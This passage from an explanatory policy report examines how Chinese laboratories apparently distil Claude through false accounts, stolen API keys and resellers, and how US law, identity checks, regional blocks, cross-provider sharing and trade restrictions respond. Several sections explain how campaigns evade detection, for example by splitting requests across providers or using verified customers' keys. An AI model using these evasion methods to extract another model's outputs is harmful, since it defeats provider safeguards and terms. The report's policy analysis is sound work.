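| Paid account in a false name | Fair, if the provider can link the account to the company | Uncertain, but stronger after a ban | Fair |
| Stolen API key | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Saved conversations bought from a vendor | Weak | Weak | Weak |

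*Rough strength of a US claim against the company that trained on the answers, leaving aside enforcement abroad.*

If legal pressure made false accounts and stolen keys riskier to use, some laboratories might buy more saved conversations instead. Just Security warns that criminal charges under any of these laws would be hard to enforce against people in China.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress in May 2025 that it should criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service. This would remove some doubts about existing law, but it would also let a company change what counts as a crime by editing its terms. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) agrees that existing computer-misuse and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against coordinated, state-affiliated campaigns, but it wants Congress to amend its main distillation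 bill to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

### Identity checks and regional blocks

A provider can also try to keep copiers from getting accounts. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to show a government-issued identity document before using some of its advanced models through the API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Such a check won't stop someone who can rent or forge documents, but it makes each new account more expensive.

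In the earlier example, a copier paid $20 for an account and kept half the answers. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $100, the effect would depend on how long each account stayed open.

| Price of an account | Banned after 670 exchanges | Banned after 50 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.20 | $0.94 |
| $100 | $0.44 | $4.14 |

*Cost per useful example, on the same illustrative assumptions as before.*

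Using Kimi K3 instead of Claude would cost the copier $1.08 per useful example. The checks and the faster bans together make Claude more expensive than that, but neither does alone.

Identity checks also exclude honest people. Some have no document that the provider accepts, and others have good reason not to give their name to an American company. The founders of a start-up may want to try a model before they register the business. The checks also cost the provider money. If each check costs $2, checking a million new customers costs $2 million. If 1% of those customers give up during the check and each would have brought in $200 of profit, the provider loses another $2 million.

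The provider could ask for identity documents only from heavy users, which would spare most people. But if it set the threshold at 100 exchanges a day, the accounts in Xiaomi's and Moonshot's campaigns would on average have stayed well below it. An identity check also doesn't stop someone who uses a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed the check, or a verified customer who relays other people's requests.

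Regional blocks mostly exclude people who are not involved in the campaigns, including students and small companies in China with ordinary uses for Claude. Because of the blocks, many of these people turn to resellers, where their requests help hide the campaigns' traffic.

Anthropic has said it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than a hundred times the estimated list price of a campaign the size of MiniMax's, so regional blocks can cost a provider much more than such a campaign would at list price. Anthropic had wider security reasons for the decision, so the figure doesn't measure what it would pay to prevent copying alone.

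### Sharing information between companies

Many campaigns use several providers at once, so each company sees only part of the traffic. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report from early April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry organisation they founded with Microsoft in 2023 to work on safety. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised providers to compare activity with cloud platforms and aggregators.

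Sharing records can make copiers much easier to detect. In the earlier example, an account sent 1,000 requests, 40 of which matched a suspicious pattern, and this raised the probability that it belonged to a copier from 0.1% to 74%. If the same operator split the requests evenly among four providers, each would see 250 requests with ten matches and put the probability at only about 0.7%. The four could restore the 74% estimate by combining their records, but they would first have to recognise that the accounts belonged together, for example from a shared payment card or network address.

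Competition law complicates such cooperation, because US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing the card numbers used by a fraud network is usually easy to defend. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. But a paying customer who trains a rival model may not count as a cyber threat. If the largest providers agreed not to serve a certain start-up, they might be acting together to keep out a competitor. The risk is lower if they share only technical signs of fraud and each decides for itself how to treat a customer.

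Sharing information about suspected customers between providers also makes mistakes more serious. A small company that one provider wrongly bans can normally move to another, but it may lose access to both if the second relies on the first one's warning. It may also be unable to appeal effectively if neither provider tells it where the suspicion came from. Sharing prompts would expose customers' private material to another company. Payment details and network addresses are safer to share, though they are personal data too.

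### What the US government has done

The White House memorandum that Michael Kratsios signed on 23 April went to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. According to Fudan University's account, the memorandum calls for government and industry to share more information and coordinate their defences, and proposes exploring ways to hold foreign organisations accountable. The same account cites a Reuters report that the State Department instructed American diplomats around the world to raise the issue with other governments.

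Congress is considering specific penalties. On 15 April, Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which concerns foreign attacks on closed American models (FDD Action (2026)). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*).

According to LegisLetter's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, the bill would have the government identify the attackers and report to Congress within 210 days, then update the report each year for three years. The State Department would publish a list of people and companies that had carried out or directed attacks in the past year, and could keep a name on its website for up to five years. The Commerce Department would have to decide within 210 days whether to restrict exports to the attackers and to companies they own at least half of.

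The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. If it doesn't pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, takes a softer approach. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on 22 October that it would direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. The bill's sponsors are the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides. Harrigan argues that rivals can stay six to 12 months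 behind American companies by copying them for 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake them if the American market falters. The guidance could help small providers that can't afford their own investigators, though it wouldn't punish copiers.

On 20 November, two House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use. The report recommends sharing threat information and penalising "illicit extraction" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its 12 recommendations also include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026). Such a ban would reduce the American market for copied models without requiring proof that any particular model was a copy. It would also affect Chinese developers who had copied nobody, and American organisations that rely on their models.

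The latest legislative action concerns chips. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says the House's bill includes three acts limiting exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and H.R. 8283 is not among them.

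### What trade restrictions could achieve

The government could also act without a new law by putting a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Just Security notes that a listing requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests, a lower standard than proof in court.

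An interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, before the disclosures of 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, and Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) covered the decision in June. By mid-October, the government had still not listed any company over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In late November, the Commerce Department listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, which was the risk that they would divert advanced chips, not model copying.

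The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges with Claude in June 2026 to the company, and the House report says that NIST called one of its models the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. The listing evidently did not prevent either, though Zhipu might have done more without it. It may even have made Claude's answers more valuable to Zhipu by making chips harder to buy.

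Just Security proposes increasing pressure in stages. The government would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If they continued, the president could forbid American cloud companies from selling them computing for training, and sanction the individuals and resellers involved. The last stage would block the laboratories' assets and cut them off from most dealings with Americans. At each stage, the government would tell them what they had to do to have the measures lifted.

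Sanctions on resellers seem the most promising measure, because one large network can serve several laboratories. But resellers already use false identities, and listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. Just Security also acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers can't easily replace. Sanctions could therefore harm companies that have nothing to do with AI.

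### The dispute over fairness

US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. An American official said the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

The accusers also accept the method. Fudan University notes that Kratsios's memo describes legitimate distillation as an essential part of AI development. The two sides disagree over where legitimate use ends. Nathan Lambert warns that broad rules would hurt academics and small laboratories, who often train on answers from stronger models. Fudan University cites his view that much of what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data, or training text written by a model. A ban on training with such text would cover much ordinary research,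 including some of the experiments described earlier.

The two House bills are narrower than that. One concerns foreign attacks on closed models, and the other would produce voluntary guidance about four countries. Jensen's proposal to criminalize breaches of terms would be more dangerous for researchers, because a university group often can't tell whether a provider will regard its model as a competitor. Identity checks and automated bans can also shut researchers out without any new law. A published research exemption would help if each group didn't have to negotiate with the provider to use it.

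Critics also object that the accusers trained on other people's work without asking. Fudan University cites a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic over about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025, a California court found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims about the pirated copies proceed, and Anthropic later settled. Johnson notes that American AI companies still face several lawsuits from media organisations and artists. Just Security, which supports sanctions, accepts that the companies may have broken websites' terms when they collected training data.

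Fudan University also accuses the United States of a double standard because American companies build on Chinese models. It cites Cursor's Composer 2, a programming model based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 shows that American companies benefit from Chinese research, but it isn't a case of unauthorized distillation, because Moonshot had published the Kimi weights for others to build on. Anthropic, by contrast, accuses Moonshot of collecting answers in violation of Anthropic's terms.

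The accusers' best reply is still that they object to the false identities and stolen keys. The California court similarly treated training on books separately from pirating them. The accusers' reply justifies action against fraud, but not a ban on distillation by a customer who pays and gives its real name. It is also weaker from a company that ignored other people's terms when it collected its own training data, even if it used no stolen cards.

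Just Security adds that authors can sue American AI companies in American courts, while those companies have little chance of enforcing a judgment in China. This is a fair distinction, though authors had to spend years and money on litigation after the training had taken place. Just Security mainly argues that the government has a security interest in keeping American models' abilities out of Chinese military systems, regardless of how the American companies behaved. That interest could justify measures against laboratories that supply the Chinese military, but it gives no reason to restrict a student or small company that trains a harmless model on the same answers.
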